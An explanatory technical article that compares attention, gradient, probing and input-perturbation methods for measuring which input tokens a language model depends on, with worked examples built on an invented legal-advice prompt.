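# How well attention, gradients and probes show which input tokens a language model depends on

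## What it means for a language model to depend on an input token

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. Some parts of the text affect the prediction more than others. To find them, researchers commonly examine the model's attention weights, its gradients, or its internal activations, which they read with small classifiers called probes. They can also change the text and see whether the output changes, without looking inside the model. Judging any of these methods requires a definition of what it means for the model to depend on a word, and the right definition is not obvious.

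Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, illustrate the problem with two requests for legal advice. In one, the model's answers respond most to the alleged crime, as they should. In the other they respond to the person's name, which ought to be irrelevant. Consider an invented prompt of the same kind:

> Police charged Jamal with shoplifting. Should he plead guilty?

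The offence should affect the advice. The name should not.

### From text to a probability for each next word

The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Shoplifting" might be one token or two, but here we can treat each word as one token. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the tokens so far. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. After the prompt above, the model might give 0.60 to "No", 0.15 to "It", and small amounts to thousands of others. A program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because each draw is random, the same prompt can produce different answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the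 Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*).

Every token starts as an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model looks up in a table learned during training. "Jamal" starts as the same vector in every prompt. The model then adds context through self-attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. At each position, the model computes three new vectors from the current one: a query, a key and a value. The glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the query as encoding what a token needs from the others, and the key as encoding what each token has that is relevant to that need. The model compares the query at one position with the keys at the positions available to it, and turns the results into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. It then sums the value vectors,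 each multiplied by its attention weight. In models that generate text from left to right, a position can use only itself and earlier positions. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that attention alone does not account for word order, so the model also needs information about each token's position.

At the word "he", for example, the model might put a weight of 0.7 on "Jamal", and the vector at "he" then carries information about Jamal. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads, and a transformer stacks many layers. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into the next-token distribution. Tracing that output back to a word is difficult because, after the first layer, the vector at "he" no longer represents "he" alone, and a later position that attends to it may be picking up information from "Jamal".

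### Gradients, probes and altered inputs

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when an input changes by a very small amount. If raising one number in the embedding of "Jamal" by 0.001 raises the model's score for "No" by 0.002, the gradient for that number is 2. A large gradient means that the output is sensitive to small changes in that number. But a slightly changed embedding is not the embedding of any word, so Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, argue that a model's behaviour very close to a word's embedding may not show how it treats real sentences. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, note that a gradient measures sensitivity to an infinitesimal change, while people usually want to know what would happen if the word were gone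 or quite different.

The usual way to build a probe, as Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards Transparent AI*, is to freeze the model, run many texts through it, collect the vectors it produces, and train a small classifier to predict some property from them. An auditor could train a probe to predict the defendant's sex from the vector at the last position of the legal prompt, then check its accuracy on prompts it has not seen. High accuracy would show that the information reached that position, but not that the model used it to produce the advice. Madsen and colleagues note that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model ignores the property. High accuracy also would not show which token the information came from, since the probe could succeed using only information from "he" and none from "Jamal".

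The most direct approach is to change the input and compare outputs. Its simplest form is occlusion, which removes one token and measures the difference:

> relevance of token i for output y = p(y given the full input) − p(y given the input without token i)

If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.60 on the full prompt and 0.35 without "shoplifting", the relevance of "shoplifting" for "No" is the difference, 0.25. Relevance can range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the token made the output less likely.

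This formula tracks a single output, but a token can change what the model generates next without changing the probability of "No". Dependence in the full sense therefore concerns the whole distribution of answers. Rauba and colleagues point out that two runs on the *same* prompt can differ by chance, so comparing one answer to the original prompt with one answer to the altered prompt is not enough. They add that answers can differ in wording but have the same meaning, so a useful comparison has to consider meaning as well.

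### A token can matter under one change and not under another

The second term of the occlusion formula also depends on how the token is removed. The tester can delete the token, mask it with a neutral placeholder, or replace it with another word, which may be a near-synonym or an opposite. These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same token.

Deleting "guilty" from the legal prompt leaves the question "Should he plead?", which a capable model may well read as a question about a guilty plea and answer as before. Replacing "guilty" with a placeholder or a near-synonym such as "culpable" might also change little, but replacing it with "innocent" reverses the sensible answer. "Shoplifting" could easily show the opposite pattern, with "stealing" in its place barely changing the advice and deletion leaving the model with no offence to advise on. In that case, the deletion test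 shows that the model depends on "shoplifting" and not on "guilty". A test that replaces "shoplifting" with "stealing" and "guilty" with "innocent" gives the opposite result.

The name has no synonym or opposite, and testing for discrimination means replacing it with a name that suggests another group. Deleting it leaves "Police charged with shoplifting", which is broken English, so any change in the output might be due to the grammar. Harbecke and Alt describe the same problem in sentiment analysis, where almost every word in a positive review would look important if the model happened to label ungrammatical text as negative.

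Harbecke and Alt also found a real case in which a word's measured relevance depends on how the word is changed. They had trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify sentiment, and it correctly labelled the phrase "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending" as negative. When they measured relevance by deletion, "forced" received little, presumably because "condescending" is enough to make the phrase negative. They then used a second model, BERT, to propose replacements for "forced" that fitted the context, and sampled 100 of them. The probability of a negative label stayed at about 1 with "cold", "old" or "low", but fell to 0.63 with "bold" and below 0.001 with "beautiful" or "sweet". Averaged over these replacements, "forced" was highly relevant. The two measures also differed across the whole development set of each task (labelled examples held back from training). Their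 average correlation was 0.60 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 on sentiment, and only 0.25 on judging whether a sentence is grammatical.

A language model depends on an input token, *with respect to a stated kind of change*, if making that change to the token changes the distribution of the model's outputs. In practice, researchers also need a measure of the distance between two distributions and a threshold below which the difference does not count. A claim that a model "does not use" a word is incomplete unless researchers specify which changes they tried.

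### Faithfulness, plausibility and coverage

An explanation of a model's output usually gives each input token an attribution score, a number that expresses its importance, or highlights the tokens with the highest scores. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on distinguishing an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that led to the model's output.

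Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical system to show that explanations can help users without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though every explanation would be false. So neither users' performance nor their approval is evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, such as one shown to a judge along with a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend.

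Highlighting "shoplifting" and "guilty" in the legal prompt would look reasonable, but whether it is faithful depends partly on what the highlighting is meant to show. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that a highlighted set can mean either that the prediction depends on these tokens or that these tokens are enough to support it. The two words might be enough for the model to give the same advice, even though swapping the name would change that advice. The highlighting would then be correct as a claim of sufficiency, but it would mislead a reader who took it as a complete list of the tokens that mattered.

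That is a failure of coverage, meaning the share of the tokens a model depends on that an explanation picks out. (The word has other uses. For Madsen and colleagues it is the share of a prediction that an explanation accounts for.) Suppose a tester has swapped six words of the prompt one at a time and knows which of them the advice depends on, and that an attribution method has highlighted three:

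| Token | Advice depends on it | Highlighted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police | no | yes | false highlight |
| charged | yes | no | missed |
| Jamal | yes | no | missed |
| shoplifting | yes | yes | correct |
| plead | no | no | correct |
| guilty | yes | yes | correct |

Precision is the share of highlighted tokens that matter, here two of three, or 67%. Recall, also called coverage, is the share of tokens that matter which the method highlighted, here two of four, or 50%. Both figures depend on which change to the input is used to test whether a token matters. If only "shoplifting" had mattered under deletion, the same highlighting would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 33%.

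When the purpose is to find out whether a model relies on a name or a group, missing a token the model depends on is worse than highlighting one it doesn't. If an explanation wrongly highlights "Jamal", someone can swap the name and find in a few more runs that the model does not rely on it. But an explanation that misses "Jamal" and shows only an offence and a plea looks proper, so nobody investigates further. American credit law reflects a similar concern. A lender who turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules, which Shanklin and colleagues examine, forbids leaving any of them out. The notices are meant partly to discourage discrimination, which they could not do if a lender were free to cite an innocuous factor when a protected characteristic had decided the case.

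A method can get full coverage by highlighting every token, but this doesn't show which tokens the model depends on. So coverage is informative only alongside precision or a limit on how many tokens the method may pick.

### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

By 2020, a series of papers had used counterexamples to show that various explanation methods were not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg considered this unproductive. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means it will fail to match the model on some inputs. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They proposed asking how faithful a method is for which models, tasks and regions of the input space, so that researchers could say when it is faithful *enough* to use. A method might do well on film reviews but badly on question answering, or be trustworthy for one prompt but not another. They left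 the formal definition to others.

Madsen and colleagues, at the interpretability developer Guide Labs, offer one. They call an attribution method faithful with respect to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance ξ, if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement: the attribution scores must predict what the interventions do, so that

> | observed change in output − change the scores imply | ≤ ξ

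The output here is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. If the attribution scores imply that masking "shoplifting" will lower the score for "No" by 2.0, and the actual drop is 1.7, the method passes with a tolerance of 0.5 and fails with a tolerance of 0.1. The family of interventions also needs to be named, because changing it can change the result. *ICE* (2026) scored attributions on Hindi text both by deleting tokens and by replacing them with retrieved text. Switching from deletion to retrieved text raised the score for GPT-2 from 65.4% to 68.8%, but lowered the score for Llama 3.1 to 35.1%, a level the paper labels anti-faithful.

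The second condition, validity, requires that training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. A model trained on masked text can treat a mask as a missing word, but an ordinary chat model has to extrapolate when a word is removed, and its output may reveal little about that word's role. This condition suits Guide Labs' own model, Steerling-8B, which is trained with masked words, but it rules out much of the deletion testing that researchers do on standard models. The most important change in the legal example, replacing "Jamal" with another name, meets the condition much more easily, because the prompt is still an ordinary English sentence of a kind that appears many times in any large model's training data.

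## How attention, gradient and probing methods score tokens

Attention weights and gradients can each give every token in a prompt an attribution score, though the scores measure different things. A probe assigns a label to a whole activation vector rather than scoring tokens, so connecting that label to particular tokens in the prompt takes extra work.

### Attention weights and their average

The softmax function turns a head's comparisons of queries with keys into attention weights. The weight that position i puts on position j is

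> α_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) ÷ Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

Here d is the number of entries in a query or key vector, and the sum runs over all positions that position i can attend to. If the scaled comparisons with three tokens are 2, 1 and 0, the attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weight of 0.67 describes one step in one head of one layer and does not describe the model's answer.

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 attention weights for each pair of positions. The simplest way to reduce them to one score is to average them. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* why averaging can go wrong. They asked Phi-3.5-mini for the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. It answered 21 yards and added that the kicker had made field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 put high weights on exactly those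 three distances in the report. Two other heads put high weights on apparently unrelated passages, and an average counts all three heads equally.

Attention weights also don't distinguish between possible outputs. At the last position of the legal prompt, the model computes one set of weights and then one distribution over next tokens. The weights are the same whether we ask about "No" or "It", so they cannot show that one word made "No" more likely and another made it less likely.

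### Attention rollout

Averaging attention weights ignores how successive layers mix information from different tokens. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, which traces the weights back through the layers to the original tokens.

Rollout has to allow for residual connections, which add each layer's result to the vector already at a position instead of replacing it. Abnar and Zuidema represent this by giving half the weight to attention and half to the position's existing content:

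> A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I
>
> rollout = A_L × … × A_2 × A_1

W is the table of a layer's attention weights, averaged over heads. I is the identity matrix, in which every position draws only on itself. Multiplying the layers' tables together adds up the weights of all the routes from an input token to a position in the top layer.

In this example, a two-layer model reads the tokens "Jamal", "denied" and "it" from left to right. Each cell below lists the invented weights that a position puts on those tokens, in that order.

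| Position | Layer 1, W | Layer 1, A | Layer 2, W | Layer 2, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamal | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| denied | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 |
| it | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.05, 0.35, 0.6 |

The model predicts the next token from the top vector at "it". The rollout score of "Jamal" for that vector is

> 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.05 + 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.25

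The 0.05 comes from "it" attending directly to the position of "Jamal" in layer 2. The 0.14 comes through "denied", which attended to "Jamal" in layer 1. The remaining 0.06 comes from "it" attending to "Jamal" in layer 1, with the result carried forward to layer 2. More than half of the name's rollout score of 0.25 comes through "denied". The same calculation gives 0.39 for "denied" and 0.36 for "it", so the three scores add up to 1. Layer 2 attention alone gives "Jamal" only 0.10, and the average of the two layers gives it 0.15.

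This arithmetic treats an attention weight as the share of information that passes between two positions. It leaves out the feed-forward networks that transform each vector between attention steps, and it assumes, rather than measures, an even split with the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema also tried a looser version, attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the largest flow from the top vector to each token. In the example it gives 0.50, 0.65 and 0.60, which are no longer shares of a whole. Attention flow also needs much more computation on long texts, because its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout.

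On a small model trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, final-layer rollout scores had an average correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each token, compared with 0.29 for raw attention weights. But on a sentiment classifier, where Abnar and Zuidema compared the scores with gradients instead, the correlations were 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, so rollout was barely an improvement. In both models, each position can attend to tokens before and after it. In a left-to-right model, every later position can draw on the first token, which inflates that token's rollout score. Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for this before using either method.

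### Weighting by the size of the value vector

A head multiplies each attention weight by a vector, and a large share of a tiny vector is still tiny. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position i as

> y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where f(x_j) is the value vector at j after the head's output transformation. They propose scoring position j by the length of what it actually contributes, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖. Suppose a full stop gets an attention weight of 0.8 and its transformed vector has length 0.1, while "Jamal" gets a weight of 0.2 and has length 2. The full stop then scores 0.08 and the name 0.40, reversing their order.

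Earlier work had found that BERT's attention heads put large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors multiplied by those weights were short, so the separator contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69. They suggest that heads attend to the separator when they have nothing useful to collect. BERT also generally gave shorter vectors to common words, a pattern that the attention weights did not show.

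The correction takes little compute and has a clear rationale, but it covers only one attention step. A long vector can still point in a direction that later layers ignore, and it may have originally come from another token.

### Learned combinations of heads

Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the heads separate and learn a coefficient for each. Their method, AT2 (Attribution with Attention), scores a source, which can be a token or a whole sentence, as

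> score(s) = Σ_h θ_h × a_h(s)

where h runs over every head in every layer, a_h(s) is the attention that the head pays to the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θ_h is the head's coefficient. Plain averaging is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal.

To find the coefficients, they took 2,000 prompts with the model's answers. For each prompt they made 32 altered versions, removing each token with probability one half by blocking all attention to it, and recorded how probable the original answer remained. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores of the tokens left in each version tracked those probabilities as closely as possible. This takes about 64,000 forward passes (runs of the model over a text) but is needed only once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of one forward pass.

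An AT2 score is a prediction, based on attention weights, of what removing a token would do. On prompts outside the training set, AT2 did about as well as a method that runs at least 32 new removals on every prompt, and training on general instructions worked about as well as training on the task at hand. Its main limitation is that it learns its coefficients from blocking tokens rather than replacing them, so a low score for "Jamal" does not rule out that another name would change the advice.

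### Gradient norm and input times gradient

Unlike attention, a gradient starts from a chosen output F, such as the model's score for "No". One backward pass, the calculation that developers use to train the network, gives the gradient of F for every entry of every token's embedding. The usual way to get one number per token is to take the length of its gradient vector:

> gradient norm of token i = ‖∂F/∂x_i‖

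Suppose an embedding has two entries, 2 and −1, and their gradients are 0.3 and 0.1. The gradient norm is √(0.3² + 0.1²), or 0.32. It measures how much F could change if the embedding moved a small fixed distance in the most effective direction. The norm is never negative, so it doesn't show whether the token supports "No" or counts against it.

Input times gradient restores the sign by multiplying each entry by its gradient and adding up:

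> input × gradient of token i = x_i · ∂F/∂x_i

For the same token, this gives 2 × 0.3 − 1 × 0.1 = 0.5. If F were linear in the embedding, F would fall by exactly 0.5 when the embedding shrinks to zero.

A token's embedding can also be compared with something other than zero. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026), which scores the steps of a model's reasoning, estimates the effect of swapping each token for an empty one that has no meaning. It multiplies the gradient by the difference between the two embeddings. If the embedding of the empty token were 1 and 1, the difference would be 1 and −2, and the score would drop from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient is the same in both cases, so the change comes entirely from the choice of replacement. The estimate is fast because it needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas actually swapping each of N tokens takes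 N forward passes.

### Integrated gradients

Real networks are not straight lines. Consider a function that rises one for one with x until x reaches 1 and stays flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so both methods above give x a score of zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a whole path instead of taking it only at the end:

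> IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂x_i dt

The path runs straight from a baseline input x′ to the real input x as t goes from 0 to 1. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output.

The match is guaranteed. Integrated gradients has a property called completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the output on the real input and the output on the baseline:

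> Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

If the model gives "No" a probability of 0.60 on the legal prompt and 0.10 on the baseline, the token scores sum to 0.50, though some can be negative. Completeness guarantees only this total, so a token's score may differ from the effect of removing that token.

Programs approximate the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, and using more points if they don't. This check detects approximation errors, but a correct total is not evidence that the scores credit the right tokens.

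The baseline is meant to represent an absence of input. For images, it can be a black picture. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues use all-zero embeddings, so the path scales the embeddings of all the words in the prompt together from zero to their full values. They acknowledge that an all-zero embedding is not a valid input, but defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) considers random baselines, for which the scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines. Scores are always relative to the baseline, so a reader needs to know the baseline to interpret them.

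Integrated gradients also depends on the choice of a straight path from the baseline to the input. For example, if F is the smaller of two numbers, and they go from 0 and 0 at the baseline to 1 and 3 at the input, integrated gradients assigns the whole change in F to the first number. A method based on Shapley values from game theory changes the numbers one at a time, averages over every order, and assigns half the change to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective", though they argued that integrated gradients was the only path method to treat interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and gives four corrected sets of conditions that only integrated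 gradients satisfies. These proofs establish which rules the scores obey, but not whether those rules are right for a language model.

The method has still helped researchers find odd behaviour. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted questions by the type of answer they call for, and found that the model associated the word "charles" with yes-or-no questions.

### Relevance propagation

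Layer-wise relevance propagation also works backwards from an output, but it divides up the output's value instead of measuring a slope. If a unit has a relevance of 2 and two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to it, a simple proportional rule passes back 1.5 and 0.5. The procedure repeats down to the embeddings, and the total relevance is the same at every layer. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted the idea to transformers and used it to score attention heads, stopping before the input tokens.

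Transformers need special rules because they multiply attention weights by value vectors and rescale vectors in normalization layers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that some early versions left out the feed-forward blocks. With suitable rules, the procedure reduces to multiplying the input by a modified gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) describes how this takes a single backward pass.

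Sundararajan and colleagues are concerned about the choice of rules in relevance propagation. They show that the method can give different scores for two networks that produce identical outputs on every input. This is a defect if the aim is to find which tokens the outputs depend on, since those tokens are the same for both networks. Someone who wants to follow the internal calculation might accept it, because the networks compute their outputs differently.

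### Jacobian Scopes and HETA

Most gradient methods explain one number, usually the score of one token. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, extend the gradient norm to other features of the next-token distribution. They start from y, the model's final vector at the last position, which it multiplies by a matrix W to get the scores of all possible next tokens. The influence of input token t is

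> influence of token t = ‖vᵀ J_t‖, where J_t = ∂y/∂x_t

J_t, the Jacobian, describes how a small change to the token's embedding moves y. The vector v picks out the kind of movement of interest, and each choice of v needs one backward pass:

- **Semantic Scope** sets v to the row of W for a chosen next token. This is the ordinary gradient norm for that token's score.
- **Fisher Scope** sets v to the direction in which a small movement of y changes the whole distribution most. It is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix, F = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where p is the vector of next-token probabilities.
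- **Temperature Scope** sets v to the direction of y itself. Lengthening y makes the distribution more sharply peaked, so this shows which tokens affect the model's confidence.

Fisher Scope is the most interesting addition because it considers the whole next-word distribution, and dependence concerns more than one word. It tracks only one direction of change, so a token that moves the distribution mainly in other directions can score low. Liu and colleagues tested the Scopes on models of up to 4 billion parameters by replacing the highest-scoring tokens with zero vectors. The Scopes matched or beat integrated gradients and input times gradient at finding tokens whose replacement made the correct next word less likely. Fisher and Temperature Scope did so without being given that word. Zero vectors are unlike anything in ordinary text, so the result needs support from tests that change the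 input more naturally.

HETA, by contrast, adds together several kinds of evidence. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that existing methods rely too heavily on straight-line approximations. An earlier anonymous draft, *Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?*, gives the score as

> score of token i = M_i × (β S_i + γ I_i)

M_i combines attention rollout with the size of the value vectors, and sums to 1 over the prompt. S_i measures curvature, or how fast the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes, so it can be large even where the gradient is zero. I_i is the KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the model's next-token predictions with and without the token masked. If β and γ are both 0.5, a token with M = 0.3, S = 0.4 and I = 0.6 scores 0.15.

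Because of the multiplication, a token with almost no attention path to the output gets almost no score, however much masking it changes the prediction. The formula for S_i uses only the part of the curvature that links a token's embedding to itself, so it leaves out interactions between different tokens, although the draft describes S_i as capturing interactions. I_i is a behavioural test, so HETA is not purely a gradient method, and it needs an extra forward pass per token. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik and colleagues removed the method's components one at a time on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J and reported that dropping M caused significant losses on all their measures.

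### From a probe back to tokens

A linear probe takes the activation vector h at some position and computes a score for each possible label c:

> score(c) = b_c + w_c · h

Training sets the numbers b_c and w_c so that the correct label scores highest as often as possible. Neither this training nor the probe's accuracy involves the model's output, and h already combines information from many tokens. A probe alone therefore shows what a position encodes, but not which input tokens the output depends on.

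Probes can test for information from a particular token if the sentences are designed so that only one word could have supplied it. Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge" and trained probes to recover a property of one word from the vector at another. For example, a probe had to predict from the vector at "questioned" whether the subject was "lawyer" or "lawyers". They used past-tense verbs, which have the same form for singular and plural subjects, so the verb itself didn't reveal the subject's number. Each probe had 4,000 training sentences and 1,000 test sentences.

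Two checks support the design. With GloVe, an older embedding that ignores context, probes did no better than chance except on the target word itself. With GPT, which processes text from left to right, they did no better than chance on any word before the target. Probes on GPT's vectors for the words after the subject noun recovered the noun's number, gender and animacy almost perfectly. BERT's vectors carried less information about gender, which probes recovered with around 75% accuracy from words other than the subject. These results trace information from one word to the position of another, which ordinary probing cannot do. However, they depend on tightly controlled sentences, and the legal prompt does not meet that condition because it contains two clues to the defendant's sex.

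The alternative is to explain the probe's own prediction. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify how two people or things in a sentence are related, for example as parent and child, just before the model generates the name of the second. They fed the probes the separate contributions of the attention heads, each of which is a sum over earlier positions:

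> Δ_h(t, j) = W_O,h (α_h(t, j) V_h(j))

This is what head h passes from position j to position t, and is essentially the vector whose length Kobayashi and colleagues measure. Because the probe is linear, its prediction can also be split by position. The TokenScore for position j is the sum of the parts of its contribution, each multiplied by how strongly the probe weights that part toward the predicted relation over its competitors. The word "mother" would have a high positive score if it made the probe choose the parent relation.

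On four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the probes picked the correct relation out of five about 90% of the time, given five examples of each. Accuracy fell to about 65% with only the information from the first name, so much of the useful signal came from elsewhere. Popovič and Färber used TokenScore to check whether the probes were just reacting to telltale words, and found that only a small share of the errors fitted that explanation.

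A TokenScore explains the probe's decision, not the model's own calculation. It also belongs to a position in the middle of the network, where the vector may already contain information from other words. The score can help someone debug a probe, but identifying the words behind the model's answer would also require linking the probe's decision to the model's calculation and the vector to the input words. The formula does neither.

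### Whole answers, access and cost

Many of these methods explain a single next token, while users usually care about a whole answer. A gradient can cover the full answer in one backward pass by starting from its log-probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Explaining each token separately is much slower. Pan, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, estimate that the computation grows with the square of the answer's length. They also find that when a model writes out long reasoning, the reasoning tokens take up most of the attribution, leaving little for the original prompt. That may accurately describe the last step, but it hides the words that started the reasoning.

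All the methods need access to the model's internals, so anyone who can only send text to a model and read its replies can't use them. Compute figures in the table are for one prompt unless stated otherwise.

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Question answered | Output explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | attention weights | one forward pass | How heavily do the heads weight this token's position? | next token, whichever it is; can average over an answer |
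| Attention rollout | attention weights in every layer | one forward pass plus matrix products | How much of the top vector traces back to this token, if weights are shares of information? | next token, whichever it is |
| Weight × vector size | attention weights and value vectors | one forward pass | How large a vector does this position contribute to a head? | one attention step |
| AT2 | attention weights; ability to block tokens during training | about 64,000 forward passes once, then less than one per answer | How much would blocking this token lower the answer's probability? | a sentence or a whole answer |
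| Gradient norm, input × gradient | gradients | one forward and one backward pass | How does the output respond to a small change in this embedding? | one token or a whole answer |
| Integrated gradients | gradients and a baseline | usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations | What share of the change from the baseline goes to this token? | one token or a whole answer |
| Relevance propagation | internals of every layer | one modified backward pass | What share of the output's value passes back to this token? | usually one token |
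| Jacobian Scopes | gradients and the output matrix | one backward pass per Scope | How strongly can a small change here move a chosen feature of the prediction? | one token's score, the distribution or its sharpness |
| HETA | attention, values, second derivatives and masking | repeated gradient calculations plus one masked run per token | Does this token have an attention path to the output, and do curvature and masking show an effect? | one token |
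| Probe on another word's position | activations | thousands of controlled sentences and a small classifier | Has information about this word reached that position? | the probe's label |
| TokenScore | attention weights, value vectors and a trained probe | one forward pass after training | Which positions pushed the probe towards its label? | the probe's label |

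## What the mathematics says each method can miss

Attribution methods are formulas, so anyone can test them on functions small enough to check by hand. These functions have only one or two inputs, but a neural network can compute them as part of something larger. If a method gives a score of zero to an input that affects the function's output, a zero from that method does not rule out dependence in a real model. Experiments are needed to measure how often a method misses dependence this way in real models.

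### Saturation

The function that motivated integrated gradients is min(x, 1), the smaller of x and 1. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, but integrated gradients from a baseline of 0 gives 1. Deletion also gives 1, because setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. The gradient is 0 because small changes, such as moving x from 2 to 1.9, have no effect. Concluding from this that x doesn't matter would overlook the effect of lowering x below 1.

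The softmax inside an attention head saturates in the same way. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens, and the first token's score is higher by 8. That token gets an attention weight of 0.9997, and the gradient of the weight with respect to the score is 0.0003. If replacing the token lowered the score by 10, the drop in the weight estimated from the gradient would be about 0.003, but the actual drop would be 0.88.

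*Can Linear Attributions Explain Nonlinear LLMs?* uses a similar function, log(1 + eᶻ), to argue for adding curvature to the gradient. But the curvature can also be zero or close to it. At z = −8, the gradient and the curvature are both about 0.0003. Raising z by 10 increases the function by 2.13, but the increase estimated from the gradient and curvature together is 0.02. For min(x, 1) at x = 2, the curvature is exactly zero. In such cases HETA would have to rely on its masking term.

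Integrated gradients handles this better because its path includes the region where the output still changes. It can still be inaccurate when a program uses only a few points, because some may fall on flat stretches. *EAP-GP* (2025) followed such a path for one connection inside a language model and found the gradient stayed close to zero over the first and last fifths. With five evenly spaced points, only three would fall where the gradient is informative.

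### Redundancy and the Shapley value

The legal prompt contains two words that reveal the defendant's sex, "Jamal" and "he". Let a and b stand for these words, with 1 meaning present and 0 meaning deleted, and let the output be 1 if the model treats the defendant as a man. If either word is enough, the output is

> f(a, b) = a + b − ab

With both words present, deletion gives "Jamal" a score of f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0. The gradient with respect to a is 1 − b, which is also 0. Both methods also give "he" a score of 0, although deleting the two words together lowers the output from 1 to 0.

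Integrated gradients detects both words. On the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal t, so the gradient with respect to a is 1 − t. Its average along the path is 0.5, so each word scores 0.5.

The Shapley value also gives each word 0.5. It comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who cooperate. For a prompt, the procedure is to start from an empty input, add the tokens one at a time, record how much the output changes when token i arrives, and average over every possible order:

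> φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of tokens, S runs over every set of tokens that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when only the tokens in S are present. The factorial factor is the share of orders in which exactly the tokens in S are added before i. With two words there are two orders. Adding "Jamal" first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it after "he" changes nothing, so its average contribution is 0.5.

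An exact calculation needs the output for every subset of tokens, which is over a million subsets for a 20-token prompt, so programs such as SHAP estimate the value from a sample of those subsets. Even an exact score doesn't show that the words are redundant. Each word would also score 0.5 if the output were (a + b)/2, but deleting either one would then lower the output by 0.5 instead of leaving it unchanged.

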